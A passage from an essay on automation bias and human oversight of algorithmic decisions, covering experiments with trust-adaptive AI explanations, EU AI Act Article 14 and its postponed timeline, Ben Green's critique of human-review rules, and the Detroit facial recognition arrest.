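Srinivasan and Thomason's main idea was to vary the explanation with the user's trust. When trust was below 5, the assistant added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a reason or two why the answer might be wrong. Laypeople with degrees answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. Working alone, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The assistants were right 71% of the time, or 64% in the overconfident version. Each person worked through 30 problems and learned the right answer after each one. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

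The researchers measured *total inappropriate reliance* by adding the rate at which people rejected right advice to the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. With two possible answers, this total falls only if people get better at telling right advice from wrong. Across several experiments, adapting the explanations reduced the total by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. These figures cover only disagreements at moments of low or high trust, and the gains across all disagreements were smaller.

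A further experiment used a real language model on the science questions. With adaptive explanations at moments of low or high trust, accuracy in disputed cases rose from 58.4% to 67.8%, and total inappropriate reliance fell from 83.5% to 68.2%. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points, a much larger improvement than in the used-car experiment.

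Some of the benefit of the counterarguments may have come from a forced wait. In the main experiments, the researchers made people wait 15 seconds before answering so that they would read the explanations, and a pause alone also reduced over-reliance. The comparison is also not fully random, because the explanations could change people's trust. If supporting explanations restored the trust of the people who were easiest to persuade, those still in the low-trust group would differ from the low-trust people who had received no explanations.

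Explaining every recommendation worked less well than adapting explanations to users' trust, and always showing a supporting explanation made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many explanations for wrong answers stop believing explanations in general.

To copy the method, an office would need to know how much its staff trusted the system at each moment. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of right and wrong answers. The estimates correlated at only 0.25 to 0.51 with people's own ratings in new sessions, and were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. The office could ask staff for a rating after every case, but they rarely learn how cases turn out, so even an honest rating might have little to do with the system's accuracy.

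The method also treats high trust as a problem whether or not it is justified. Suppose the housing official always follows the system and gets 80 files right. If counterarguments led her to reject its advice in ten of the 38 disputed files, and she picked those ten no better than chance, she would get only about 77 right. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a concern when the AI is much more accurate than the person, and propose that future designs compare trust with the system's reliability.

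### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Legislators have mostly tried to secure good decisions by requiring human oversight of the system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires it for uses classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must provide such a system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

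This duty does not apply yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules shortly before then. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

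The rules generally exempt a system that was in use before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A city that installed high-risk benefits software in 2026 and never changed its design could therefore use it for four years before Article 14 applied.

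The amending regulation did not change the wording of Article 14, but it relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

Even when it applies, the awareness duty may achieve little. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the automation. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. A supplier can put a warning on the housing official's screen, but cannot control her caseload or her manager's 20-minute form. The same paper points out that the requirement would be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but would find it harder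 to check that an official remains aware of automation bias.

The clause also warns only about relying too much. An official already relies too little on a system that is more accurate than she is if she follows its advice only half the time when they disagree. If the warning makes her more suspicious of all the system's advice, her decisions will get worse.

### Green's case against human-review rules

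Green, who was at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. By oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. His argument runs as follows:

1. Algorithms used by governments can be inaccurate, biased or too rigid for individual cases.
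2. Human-review rules allow governments to use them on the assumption that a person will correct these faults.
3. People can't reliably correct them.
4. The rules therefore leave the faults in place, while reassuring the public and shifting blame to frontline staff.
5. Governments should stop relying on human review as their main protection.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which Green defends separately for each kind of rule. Some rules restrict decisions made *solely* by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can satisfy them by having someone approve every recommendation without thinking, and most high-stakes public systems already leave the final decision to a person. Other rules rely on officials' discretion. Green argues that people usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms, and cites judges who rejected recommendations that defendants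 be released and were often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

The strictest rules, in seven of the 41 documents, require *meaningful* oversight. Under these rules, the reviewer should generally be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand the system and weigh all relevant information. Green replies that officials are often free to disagree already, that explanations don't reliably improve their judgment, and that people unknowingly give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises.

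Some guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that review is not meaningful. This can give officials an incentive to override correct recommendations. If a system is right in 95 of 100 cases and officials feel obliged to override ten, at least five of those overrides must be wrong.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the third premise. It shows that review often fails and that overrides are often poor on average, but some reviewers do well. Green himself mentions the call screeners in Allegheny County who caught many of a faulty tool's errors. He also accepts that the question is open, and that oversight might improve if reviewers decided first, received training, or needed a supervisor's approval for overrides.

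He remains sceptical because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. In his view, judging a prediction's quality is harder than making one.

### When review can work

The best reply to Green is that a reviewer can improve on a system without being more accurate than it overall. Suppose the housing official overrides the system in only eight files, where a landlord has told her something that isn't in its data. If seven of those overrides are right and one is wrong, she gets 86 files right, compared with 80 for the system alone and 70 for her alone.

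To correct a system's errors, a reviewer needs information the system lacks, enough time to get it, and the authority to act on it. The Allegheny screeners had such information because they could open the correct records. A housing official with three minutes per file doesn't have time to get it by phone. One who must write for 20 minutes after each override is formally allowed to overrule the system but is discouraged from doing so.

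Reviewers who can override an algorithm and have information it lacks don't always improve its decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges who had both advantages, and about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm. An agency therefore needs to test whether its own reviewers improve the system's decisions.

Green's proposal would similarly require an agency, before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, to justify in writing why it was suitable and present evidence that the planned human review worked. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. An office with well-informed reviewers could meet this standard, so the reply is largely compatible with his proposal, but it conflicts with his stronger claim that human review cannot provide the protection legislators want.

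The reply also doesn't answer one of Green's objections. Good reviewers can correct errors, but they can't make it acceptable to use a system that violates people's rights even when it is accurate. He thinks successful review might make such a system harder to oppose.

The dispute over facial recognition in Detroit tests both positions. Green recounts that the city's police arrested a black man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong, the first known case of its kind in the United States. In 2021 the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. Green blames the chief and the suppliers for choosing to use a poorly tested technology known to be less accurate on black faces.

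The chief was right that the review failed, because the investigators had the authority to reject the match and a careful comparison should have shown that it was wrong. But according to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, about four of every 100 matches would be right. A reviewer who kept all the right matches and rejected 90% of the wrong ones would still pass on about ten wrong ones, so most of the people the police pursued would be innocent.

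Police officers may be much worse reviewers than this. Green reports that officers in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

Independent evidence, such as a suspect's whereabouts at the time of the crime, would give the reviewer information that the match doesn't contain. A department could require such evidence before any arrest, which would make review far more useful than comparing the same two photographs again. The investigators could have sought it without such a rule, but only the department's leaders could decide whether to use a system that produced so many false matches. Green would ban police facial recognition altogether, partly because he objects to the surveillance itself, which better review wouldn't change.
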